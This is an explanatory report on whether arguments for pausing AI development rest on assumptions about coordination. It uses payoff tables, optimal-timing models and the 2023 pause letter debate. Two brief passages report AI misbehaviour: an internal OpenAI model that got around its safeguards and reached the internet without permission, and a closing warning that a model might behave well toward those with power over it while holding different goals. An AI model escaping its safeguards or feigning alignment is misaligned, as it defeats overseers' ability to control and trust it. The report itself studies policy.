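# Whether arguments for pausing AI development rest on assumptions about coordination

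## What an argument for a pause has to assume

A pause in AI development means that developers stop building AI systems more capable than today's, either for a set time or until some condition is met. Pacing means slowing down so that safety work can keep up, without necessarily stopping. Racing means developing as fast as possible, whatever the state of safety work. The idea of a pause became widely known in March 2023, when the signatories of an open letter asked for a six-month halt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes a second public statement, from October 2025, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all work of economic value. By the end of 2026, two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, had each delayed training some of their own models.

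Most people who argue for a pause begin with danger. They say that AI systems may become too capable for anyone to control, and that more time would make the systems safer. But their argument also depends on whether rivals would stop too or take the lead, whether anyone could check a promise to stop, and whether researchers and governments would do anything useful with the time. These are claims about how people would behave, and critics who answer that rivals will race anyway are making one too. According to Roussel and colleagues, most criticism of a ban on superintelligence is of this kind, disputing whether the ban is feasible rather than whether it is desirable. To find out how far the case for a pause depends on assumptions about coordination, one has to separate the claims about danger from the claims about behavior.

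### What can stop, who stops it, and for how long

A pause would most obviously halt training. Developers build a large model in stages, starting with pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large body of text and other data. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30, 2026 that the company had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. He said the decision was proactive and not a response to any security incident. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* puts the delay at six weeks or more. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

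A developer can also finish a model and then delay using it for AI research. Anthropic is trying this with models that advance the frontier of AI capabilities, waiting 14 days after training each one before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Lotz describes the wait as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds better versions of itself without human guidance.

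A pause could also stop releases, and governments have already intervened in those. Fortune (2026) reported that export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models out of use for several weeks in 2026. OpenAI also had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. But a model that the public cannot use still exists inside the company. The model that reached the internet without permission was internal, so a halt on releases would not have prevented this.

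In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, separates individual from collective restraint. He describes two ways for an actor to stop by itself. It can burn a lead, which means using its head start to work on safety without falling behind, or it can drop out of the race and accept that others will pass it. Collective restraint needs some interaction between actors, such as an agreement between companies, a national law that binds all of them, or a treaty.

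A pause can end on a set date, as a pause of six months or 14 days does, or when a condition is met. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses the name *Halt* for a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems until the field has justified confidence that it can go on without catastrophic risk, which might last for decades. Pacing can also work through conditions. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating the time at which AIs above a given capability level appear in a jurisdiction, and OpenAI's leaders have proposed that developers put safeguards in place before their systems cross each of a series of thresholds. What a pause with a set end date achieves depends on what people do before then. If the pause ends on a condition, somebody has to judge whether it has been met, and the developers who are waiting will want the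 answer to be yes.

### Four conclusions that go by the same name

Someone who supports "a pause" may be defending any of four claims:

- The world would be better off if everyone stopped.
- One particular company or state should stop.
- People should campaign for an agreement to stop.
- Governments and developers should build the means of stopping now, whether or not anyone ever uses them.

The claim that the world would be better off if everyone stopped developing AI is about a future in which everyone complies, so pointing out that China would not comply doesn't refute it. Carlsmith thinks that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably restrain AI development a good deal. He is much less sure about restraint in practice, because international restraints could concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage.

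Even if everyone should pause, it does not follow that any one company or state should stop alone. If one stops and the others don't, the others still pose the risk it wanted to avoid, and it loses whatever influence its position gave it. But some reasons for stopping alone hold whatever the others do. Carlsmith mentions an actor that refuses to be the one that destroys humanity, even if someone else will do it anyway.

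Campaigning for a pause requires assuming less. A campaigner can think an agreement unlikely and still think the attempt worthwhile, as long as failure would not leave matters much worse. Failure might make things worse, because a badly run campaign can produce a backlash and no gain in safety. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argues that no individual actor is willing to stop alone, so survival depends on slowing down together.

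Gao wrote that in support of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, which concerns only the means of stopping. Its 1,224 signatories, all employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to back international work on the technical methods and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, stresses that they did not call for a change of pace now, and he credits much of the letter's broad support to that distinction. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed but said he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* makes the same distinction, placing an "Off Switch", the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI activities, before any decision to halt. Building such a switch is a smaller commitment than a pause,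 but it also assumes that whoever controls the switch will not abuse it, and some opponents of the letter spoke of international tyranny.

### Three kinds of premise and a test

Each of these conclusions rests on three kinds of premises. A technology premise is a claim about AI systems, such as how likely they are to cause a catastrophe or how fast research lowers that risk. A response premise is a claim about what people, companies or states would do if someone proposed, began or agreed to a pause. A value premise is a claim about how good or bad the outcomes are, including the cures and wealth that a pause would delay.

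Writers seldom keep these premises apart. In a single sentence, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons. The first, that authoritarian states must not build AI first, combines a response premise (they would carry on) with a value premise (their winning would be very bad). The second, that AI has great benefits, is a value premise. The third, that AI can be built safely, is a technology premise. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Taken literally, this means that rejecting the technology premise alone would overturn the conclusion, even though the worry about authoritarian states would be as pressing as before.

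Response premises are easy to miss when they do not concern rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slower progress and added that "we must make wise use of the time we gain". A pause would achieve little if its participants wasted the time, even if they all kept to it. Response premises can also lead people to rule out a pause without discussing it. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* caricatures people who believe they might build a machine able to remake the world, yet dismiss stopping because it would require coordinating many people.

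This report tests each case below by keeping its premise about the technology, changing its premise about how rivals would respond, and checking whether the conclusion still follows. It then does the reverse. A conclusion rests on coordination if it fails when rivals behave differently. If it holds whatever they do, the remaining dispute is about the technology or about values. The test can identify which premises people ought to be arguing about, but not which are true.

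Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, explicitly makes whether a pause should continue depend on coordination. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he calls for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then making a serious attempt at an international deal. He would resume only if negotiation failed and China's leadership seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. His view of the danger is the same in both cases. Carlsmith recommends the reverse exercise to people who dismiss the danger, which is to ask what they would think of restraint if they changed their minds about the risk. Those who would still oppose a pause have an objection about coordination or values, even if they have so far argued only about the risk.

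### Two developers and one choice

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the test more exact. Its central idea is equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no side can do better by changing only its own choice. Roussel and colleagues explain it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because neither friend gains by leaving alone, but the theory does not predict which shop they will end up in.

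Now suppose two developers each either stop or race. The numbers are invented. If both stop, the outcome is worth 50 to each. A developer that builds the new system first, and safely, gets 100. One that comes second to a safe system gets 40, because some of the benefits spread. A catastrophe is worth 0 to both, and r is the probability that racing causes one.

A developer that races alone expects 100(1−r), and the one that stops expects 40(1−r). If both race, each has an even chance of being first, so each expects 70(1−r), which is the average of 100 and 40 multiplied by the chance of survival. The table gives the payoff to one developer at several levels of risk.

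| Risk of catastrophe | Both stop | It races alone | Both race | It stops alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 80 | 56 | 32 | Both prefer racing |
| 40% | 50 | 60 | 42 | 24 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% | 50 | 40 | 28 | 16 | Coordination game |
| 60% with one racer, 80% with two | 50 | 40 | 14 | 16 | Stopping is best in every case |

When r is below 2/7, about 29%, both developers would be worse off by their own standards if they agreed to stop than if they both raced, so they face no dilemma.

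If the risk is between 29% and 50%, both developers would rather both stop than both race, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. At a risk of 40%, a developer whose rival stops earns 60 points by racing and 50 by stopping, and one whose rival races earns 42 by racing and 24 by stopping. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and its only equilibrium is for both to race. Exchanging promises to stop does not help, because each developer would gain by breaking its own. A penalty of more than 10 points for breaking an agreement would help, because each developer would then do better by keeping the agreement if its rival kept it.

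Once the risk exceeds 50%, racing against a developer that has stopped yields less than stopping too. At a risk of 60%, for example, it yields 40 instead of 50. Racing is still the best response to a rival who races, yielding 28 instead of 16. Each developer therefore prefers to stop if the other stops and to race if the other races, which makes this a coordination game, also called a stag hunt or trust game. It has two equilibria, both stopping and both racing. Both developers prefer the one in which they stop, but doubt about what the other will do keeps them from it.

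The more dangerous the technology, the less a developer needs to trust its rival before stopping makes sense. Suppose the developers choose without seeing each other's choice, and p is the probability that the rival stops. At a risk of 60%, stopping is worth 50p + 16(1−p) and racing is worth 40p + 28(1−p), so stopping is the better choice when p exceeds 12/22, or about 55%. If the risk is 80%, whether one developer races or both do, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 17%.

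The boundaries also depend on how the outcomes are valued. If a catastrophe is scored at −100 instead of 0, the prisoner's dilemma begins at a risk of about 12% and the coordination game at 25%. If a catastrophe stays at 0 but coming second is worth nothing, the coordination game still begins at 50%, because that boundary depends only on whether a developer would want to race against a rival that has stopped. However, at a risk of 60%, the confidence the developer needs that its rival will stop rises from 55% to 67%. Fear of losing the race is therefore a reason to want better assurance, but it does not by itself turn a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma.

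The public debate has mostly assumed that labs and countries face a prisoner's dilemma. When employees signed the July letter, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called their position "the classic prisoner's dilemma", since any lab or country that slowed down alone would risk defeat. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes the same structure to advocates of racing, sets it out as a table of payoffs, and then disputes it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work.) The paper cautions readers to put little weight on the numbers in its table beyond their order. The order is enough to determine which game a given table describes. But the sizes of the numbers determine the level of risk at which one game becomes another, so two people who rank the outcomes the same way at one level of risk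 can disagree about what happens at another.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that the situation is clearly an arms race, because going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish actor. The fact that companies are racing is consistent with this doubt, since both sides racing is also an equilibrium of the coordination game. In a similar example from Carlsmith, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, there is a strong case for rushing too, because it lowers the risk and gives you the better outcome if all goes well. If the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, which could easily seem too much for any victory to justify.

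The example so far assumes that a second racer adds no risk. Carlsmith points out that it might, because one side's attempt to make its system safe could fail where the other's succeeds. If the risk is 60% with one racer and 80% with two, a developer whose rival races gets 16 by stopping and 14 by racing. If the rival stops, the developer gets 50 by stopping and 40 by racing. Stopping is best either way, so the only equilibrium is for both to stop. With a 60% risk from one racer, this result requires the risk from two to exceed about 77%. The risk from two would be 84% if the projects were wholly independent and either could ruin everyone. If they failed for exactly the same reasons, it would stay at 60% and the coordination game would return.

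*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a more complex model with a similar pattern. Two profit-seeking firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full stop to maximum speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms face a hazard, a chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The economists look for equilibria in which each firm responds only to the current state of play. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium, and two firms whose capabilities are level with each other and with safety cannot sustain permanent joint pacing. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and when the hazard is high, pacing is an equilibrium but racing is not. Faster safety research favours pacing, but the racing equilibrium remains even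 when research is almost as fast as development at full speed. Others have built such models for rival states.

All of this assumes that the two developers see the same risk. Suppose one puts it at 60% and the other at 20%. The developer with the lower estimate races whatever its rival does, because it believes racing is the better choice either way. The more cautious developer, knowing this, does better by racing too. In Carlsmith's version of this difficulty, an actor who does not believe in the danger may not even want everyone to slow down, and then the situation is neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt. A premise about how a rival will respond is therefore partly a claim about what the rival believes about the technology, and evidence that persuades only one side may not change what either does.

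The response premise that an argument for a pause needs therefore depends on its technology premise. At a low risk in the example, no assumption about the rival makes stopping attractive. At a middling risk, the argument needs enforcement, because goodwill will not keep the two sides from racing. At a high risk, it needs each side to have enough confidence in the other, and where a second racer makes things much worse, it needs nothing from the rival. Lifland and Amodei differ over how much China has to do because they differ over how long it takes to make AI safe. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so he concludes that China's cooperation is probably necessary. Amodei does not say so outright, but Lifland reads him as thinking that a slowdown within the United States could be enough.

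## When one decision-maker would choose to wait

Suppose a single planner decides when the world builds superintelligence, and everybody obeys. The planner still has to weigh the danger of building it now against what people lose by waiting. If even this planner would build at once, rivals who agreed to wait for safety research would be worse off by the planner's standards, even if they kept the agreement perfectly.

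### The value of one more year

The planner has to weigh the lower risk from waiting against the delayed benefits. In an example with invented numbers, launching today carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. Safety research lowers the risk to 20% × e^(−kt) after t years, where k is the rate at which the risk falls. Each year of delay reduces the value of success by 1%, because people go without the benefits. If success today is worth 100 and catastrophe is worth 0, launching after t years has an expected value of 100 × e^(−0.01t) × (1 − 0.2e^(−kt)).

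Let p be the risk of catastrophe from launching at a given moment. Waiting gains value at a rate of kp a year, because catastrophe becomes less likely, and loses value at a rate of 0.01(1 − p) a year, because delay is only a loss if the launch would have succeeded. The best moment to launch is when these rates are equal, which happens when p has fallen to 0.01/(k + 0.01).

| k | Fall in risk per year | Best wait | Risk at launch | Expected value (80 if launched now) |
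|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3% | None | 20% | 80.0 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 3.6 years | 16.7% | 80.3 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 7.9 years | 9.1% | 84.0 |
| 0.3 | 26% | 6.1 years | 3.2% | 91.1 |
| 1 | 63% | 3.0 years | 1.0% | 96.1 |

When research is slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the delay, and when research is fast, the planner doesn't need to wait long. The planner waits longest, about eight years, when research speed is between these extremes. A long wait can also bring very little benefit. At k = 0.05, the planner waits more than three and a half years to gain a third of a point, and any further loss from organizing the pause could cancel that gain.

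The planner's choice to wait depends on the starting risk, p. Waiting is better only if k exceeds the yearly loss from delay multiplied by (1 − p)/p. At a starting risk of 20%, k must exceed 0.04, which is four times the yearly loss. At 5% it must exceed 19 times the loss, and at 75% only a third of it. Estimates of p span this whole range. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, takes from the AI Futures Project a 75% probability of catastrophe if development goes ahead at full speed, and cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%.

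### What delay costs, and to whom

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people alive today. He compares it to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal, since 170,000 people die every day without it. He begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. People have on average about 40 years left. If a successful launch cut death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, they would have about 1,400. Launching would then raise average life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below about 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages out to about 40 years. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

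The planner becomes more cautious when waiting is also an option. In Bostrom's timing model, the harm from delay is that 2.5% of people die each year before the launch. The planner launches once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the much lower rate after it, and r corresponds to k in the example. The formula is almost the same as in the example, but the yearly loss from delay is 2.5% instead of 1%, which greatly shortens the wait. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's planner waits eight months, while the planner in the example waits almost eight years.

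The better life after the launch would be, the sooner Bostrom's planner would launch, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, the planner would still wait if the risk was high and falling fast enough, because a better future also gives the planner more reason to make sure of reaching it.

Changes in values alone can move the launch date by decades. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a case in which the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year. A planner who values all future years of life equally launches at once, while one who discounts the future by 3% a year waits 29 years. If life after the launch is twice as good as before it, even the planner who discounts launches at once.

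Bostrom leaves future generations out of these calculations, though he notes that very long delays that lowered the risk of extinction could in theory be best for them. Someone who cares mainly about the long-term future might count each year of delay as a loss of 0.1% instead of 1%. With that one change, the planner in the example with k = 0.03 waits about 61 years instead of not waiting at all. Delay still has a downside on this view, because superintelligence could reduce other threats to humanity's survival, such as engineered pandemics. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all the others combined, and to raise it otherwise.

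People alive today would also disagree about when to launch. The old and the sick have less time to wait, and people whose lives are bad have less to lose if an early launch goes wrong. Bostrom therefore thinks that giving priority to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier.

### Stopping for good, and spreading AI slowly

In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) asks under what conditions society should continue rapid AI progress or stop it. According to Bostrom's summary, the planner in Jones's model decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. Because that risk never falls, a temporary pause would achieve nothing, and the planner has to decide when to stop for good.

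How much risk this planner accepts depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year and brings a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and that people keep the income they have reached when the planner switches the AI off. The planner stops when welfare multiplied by the chance of survival is highest. Let c be income as a multiple of today's. If welfare is 5 + ln(c), it rises without limit as income grows, and the planner runs the AI for 50 years and accepts a 39% chance of extinction. If welfare is 6 − 1/c, it starts at the same level and at first rises just as fast, but can never exceed 6. The planner then stops after six years and accepts a 6% chance. Bostrom reports the same sensitivity in Jones's results, and adds that the planner tolerates far more risk if AI also lowers death rates.

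Jones's model leaves out any safety benefit from pausing. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends it to include pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code that calculates the best length of pause. In the corrected results, some pausing is best in cases the original results had missed.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) is about how fast to adopt a new technology in many sectors of the economy while society learns about its risks, especially misuse. The two economists find that adoption should be gradual, typically slow at first and faster later. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technological growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly. A more useful technology can then also do more harm, so there is more to gain from learning about the risks before relying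 on it. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes their tentative policy conclusion as slower deployment, with a tax on machine learning and restrictions on its use in particular sectors.

Acemoglu and Lensman want society to slow the spread of AI through the economy, which could happen while developers keep building stronger models. Jones's planner may stop permanently, without expecting the time to make AI safer. Only Bostrom's calculation directly concerns a pause that makes a later launch safer, and its result depends on k.

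### What makes the risk fall

Nobody has measured k. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a figure that has a month of safety research at the usual level of effort removing 8.3% of all later danger, which corresponds to a k of about 1. He started from the AI Futures Project's judgment that having assessors cap each company's risk would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%, and assumed that such a regime works like a 12-month pause. The 8.3% figure is therefore inferred from an opinion about outcomes, and Gan presents it as a scenario, not an estimate.

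Part of k is technical. Researchers may be unable to learn much about superhuman systems until they have systems that are nearly superhuman. Critics of the 2023 letter expected safety research to stagnate during a pause for the same reason. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once AGI exists, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help with their work. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls by 5% a year for the five years before AGI, then at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for another year, and more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause begins when AGI exists and lasts about nine months. If the planner could also shorten the five years before AGI, the best launch date would be about 1.3 years from now instead of almost six. Bostrom advises moving quickly towards AGI and being ready to slow down just before full deployment.

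Gan shows that an early pause can work better than a late one, even when stronger models make research more productive. His scenario covers the 18 months from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. If research becomes three times as productive over that period, a 12-month pause still works best at the start, because what researchers learn early protects every later model. The best starting point moves to month nine only if half of that early knowledge also becomes useless as models improve. Bostrom assumes a far larger jump in productivity, so the two results are compatible. Anyone arguing for a late pause has to show that the jump is large or that early safety work does not carry over to later models.

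Waiting can also be dangerous, because existing models can cause a catastrophe during a pause. If researchers learn nothing in that time, a pause only prolongs the danger. In Gan's scenario, the danger from existing models is small at first but grows with their capability, and by the last few weeks of development a pause does more harm than good.

The rest of k is a response premise, because it depends on what people do with the time. In Gan's scenario, a developer stops research on stronger models and chooses how to use its computing power. If it gives all of that power to customers, safety research continues at half its usual speed, since some learning comes from studying models already in use. If it gives the freed power to safety research, that research runs at 2.16 times its usual speed. On these assumptions, and with the same technology in both cases, a 12-month pause reduces later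 danger to about 60% of what it would have been without the pause if customers get all the power, and to about 11% if safety research gets the freed share.

The same test applies to the worked example. Suppose safety researchers could achieve k = 0.3 if funders paid for the work, companies gave them access to models, and governments set up competent evaluators. If these people do only a tenth of what they could, k is 0.03, and the planner goes from waiting six years to not waiting at all, even though there is no rival who could cheat. A pause helps only through what people do during it, so the case for waiting includes a claim about human behavior even when there is nobody to coordinate with abroad.

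Bostrom also stresses that safety tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. When he adds tests to his model, the best plan changes from launching on a fixed date to launching early if the tests go well and waiting longer if they go badly. Testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about five in one scenario and shortens it from 6.3 years to 4.2 in another.

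### Why a real developer cannot just follow the planner

A decision-maker with no rivals can have a strong case for waiting. Someone who puts the risk at 20% and thinks research can lower it by a quarter every year should want the world to wait several years if the loss from delay is 1% a year. Even at Bostrom's figure of 2.5%, they should want to wait about three years. Someone who puts the risk at 1% will rarely find a pause worthwhile, and no treaty would change that, although they might still want to slow a race that made developers careless.

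Even a strong case for waiting assumes that one person controls the launch date. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* (2024) assumes that society can make a collective decision about AI, and calls this "a big if!" Bostrom similarly says of his own models that nobody has a knob for setting the date. A pause might move the work to less scrupulous developers, or come so early that people see it as pointless and refuse to pause later when it would help. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

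Real developers also have different interests from the planner, so a company could agree with the planner about every fact and still launch sooner. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms adopt a technology inefficiently when they don't bear all the damage it does to others. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, finds that humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more.

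The leader also has less time to wait than the planner. Gan reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped, and he asks what a regulator could achieve with 12 months of delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as his scenario assumes, no schedule can meet that deadline and keep the monthly risk under his chosen limit. In the worked example with k = 0.3, a leader that paused alone for a year would cut the risk from 20% to about 15%, while the planner would cut it to about 3% by waiting six years. The leader could get the rest of that reduction only if its rival waited too.

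## The 2023 letter for a six-month pause and the claim that it would backfire

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated March 22, called on all AI labs to pause together. They were to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, immediately and for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly.

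Other AI research could continue. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers were also to help policymakers set up regulators, track large stocks of computing power, make companies liable for harm and fund safety research.

### What the letter assumed

The table classifies the letter's main statements. For each demand, it also gives what must be true for the demand to make sense.

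| Statement or assumption | Kind of premise |
|---|---|
| AI that can compete with human intelligence poses profound risks | Technology |
| Labs are in an out-of-control race | Behavior today |
| Nobody can understand, predict or reliably control the systems | Technology |
| Current systems are becoming competitive with humans at general tasks | Technology |
| Unelected tech leaders must not decide whether to build minds that could replace us | Value |
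| Developers should build powerful AI only when confident that its risks are manageable | Value |
| All key actors would join a pause that others can check | Response |
| Governments would step in if the labs did not act | Response |
| Labs and experts would use the time to write safety protocols | Response |
| Such protocols can make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt | Technology |
| Developers and policymakers would build up regulation quickly | Response |
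| Society has paused dangerous technologies before and can do it again | Response |

The statement about a race is in tension with the hope that all key actors would join. If labs are racing out of control, they may well not stop when someone asks them to. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) addressed this nine days later. The institute's staff believed that the labs would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure. This describes a coordination game, in which each lab wants to stop if the others do. If some labs thought the risk was low, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma or not want to stop at all, and a public commitment would not be enough. The staff added that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, which is another response premise.

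Six months is also a short time for research. In the planner's example from the previous section, where launching now carries a 20% risk, six months of well-used research (k = 0.3) lowers the risk to about 17%. If people do only a tenth as much research, the risk falls only to 19.7%, and the delay does slightly more harm than good. The institute conceded that the work it wanted would take longer than six months. It hoped the pause would get companies to start coordinating and channel political will, so the letter's proposal depended on coordination both to begin the pause and to make it worthwhile.

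Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at the launch, including Elon Musk, Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. By May 5 the institute had 27,565 signatures, and *AI Pause Debate Week*, the introduction to an online debate held that September, put the number at 30,000. The labs did not agree to a pause and governments did not impose one. This counts against two of the letter's response premises, but it is not evidence about how dangerous the systems were. It also does not prove that the labs preferred racing, since a lab in a coordination game will keep racing as long as it doubts that the others will stop.

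The blogger Scott Alexander, who summarized the September debate in *Pause For Thought*, reports that the organizers could not find anyone to argue for the six-month pause, even among people who had signed the letter. Most people expected the companies to need more than six months of preparation before training their next big model, in which case the pause would have stopped very little. The letter was a compromise between stronger positions, and Alexander thought people had signed it to support one of those. Some wanted to wait until regulators were ready, others wanted a total stop, and others wanted a "surgical" pause, timed for just before AI became dangerous.

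### Technologies that people have held back

In a footnote, the Future of Life Institute named four things that society had already paused: human cloning, heritable changes to human genes, eugenics, and gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous to study them. Katja Grace had made a fuller case three months earlier in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published by AI Impacts. She argued that people assume too quickly that nobody can slow a valuable technology. Her counterexamples include nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering, recreational drugs and much medical research. She writes that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

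Grace's most useful examples here are human cloning and genetic modification, because countries hardly pursue them even though they might gain an advantage, and to her knowledge those countries never explicitly agreed to hold back. When a scientist in China edited the genes of babies, the authorities imprisoned him. Grace also mentions penicillin, which nobody was trying to slow. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mold on bacteria in 1928, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

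These cases are good evidence that people don't inevitably build whatever is profitable, but they are weaker evidence about how rivals behave. In most of them, no government believed that a competitor who went ahead would gain a decisive and lasting lead, as many advocates of racing believe about AI. Grace includes nuclear and biological weapons, where the fear of losing was real, but she wonders whether some of these weapons were useful at all.

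The Future of Life Institute relied in particular on the precedent of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Biologists halted experiments with it in the 1970s because they feared the hazards. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, leading scientists and government experts prohibited some experiments and drew up rules that let the rest go ahead safely, and biotechnology then made great progress.

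Restraint was easier for these biologists than it would have been for AI companies in 2023. The people who proposed the halt did such experiments themselves and belonged to a small community that worked mostly in universities on public money. The biotechnology industry barely existed, so they lost little in sales by waiting. They could also name the experiments that worried them and match the precautions to each. Few AI developers would have had to stop, but these were companies with investors and competitors, and the prominent signatories listed with the letter include nobody who ran OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind.

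Grace doesn't think coordination always needs a treaty. Almost nobody eats sand, for example, because almost nobody gains by it and everyone knows this. If AI were so dangerous that whoever built it could expect to lose by it, good information might be most of what is needed to stop people from building it.

She makes the point with a small game. Building AI costs a player one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose all ten of their units. Building alone then has an expected value of −1, compared with 0 if neither builds. If the rival builds, building too is worth −6 and holding back is worth −10, so each player does best by matching the other. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the risk is below 45%, and a coordination game like this one if it is between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, neither player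 has a reason to build, whatever the other does.

In another of Grace's models, going slowly is the better choice even when the risk is low and the rival is racing. Unsafe AI causes a catastrophe 7% of the time, and half of each side's safety work also benefits the other. With her other settings, a developer does best by putting everything into safety and giving up any chance of finishing first, because this makes the likely winner's system safer. The result depends on the assumption that the rival will use the research, which is a response premise, and Grace warns that her models are sensitive to their settings.

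### The claim that safety research needs stronger models

Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), her contribution to the September debate, that a pause would make safety research worse, drive AI development to less careful places and end in a sudden jump in capability. She was then head of interpretability (the study of how AI models work internally) at the research group EleutherAI.

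Belrose's argument about research rests mostly on a premise about technology. She thinks alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, advances by trial and correction, so a pause that limited researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4 would cut them off from what they most need to study. She points to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general-purpose system to experiment on and worked mainly on theory. She thinks this work achieved very little and expects the same during a pause, with plausible but false ideas becoming orthodoxy. That last prediction depends on how researchers would use the time.

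Several commenters replied that existing models left plenty of research to do. One thought GPT-4 alone could provide material for hundreds of doctoral theses, or about five years of experiments. Another noted that interpretability researchers were still struggling with models the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. Belrose answered that she expected research of considerably lower quality, not a literal return to pure theory.

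Another commenter pointed out that a pause would hold back capabilities as well as safety research. If everything stopped and researchers learned nothing, the pause would be pointless, as it is for the planner when k is close to zero, but the world would be no closer to a more dangerous system. Belrose's claim that a pause would backfire therefore depends on something continuing to advance while the careful developers pause, such as developers elsewhere or the hardware.

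Work from 2026 supports a weaker version of Belrose's claim about research. Bostrom's model favors a late pause and Gan's mostly favors an early one, because the models rest on different assumptions about the gains from studying stronger systems. Nobody has measured those gains, so the size of the effect Belrose describes is still unknown.

Her confidence about alignment has held up less well. In 2023 she wrote that researchers could already align GPT-4 "pretty well", and found it hard to imagine how it could be much more aligned. She also called neural networks "white boxes", because researchers can read and change every number inside them. A commenter replied that seeing all the numbers is far from understanding them, because researchers don't know what each one does. Others warned that a model might behave well towards the people who have power over it while having different goals from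 theirs. *Pause For Thought* attributes this warning to Steven Byrnes.

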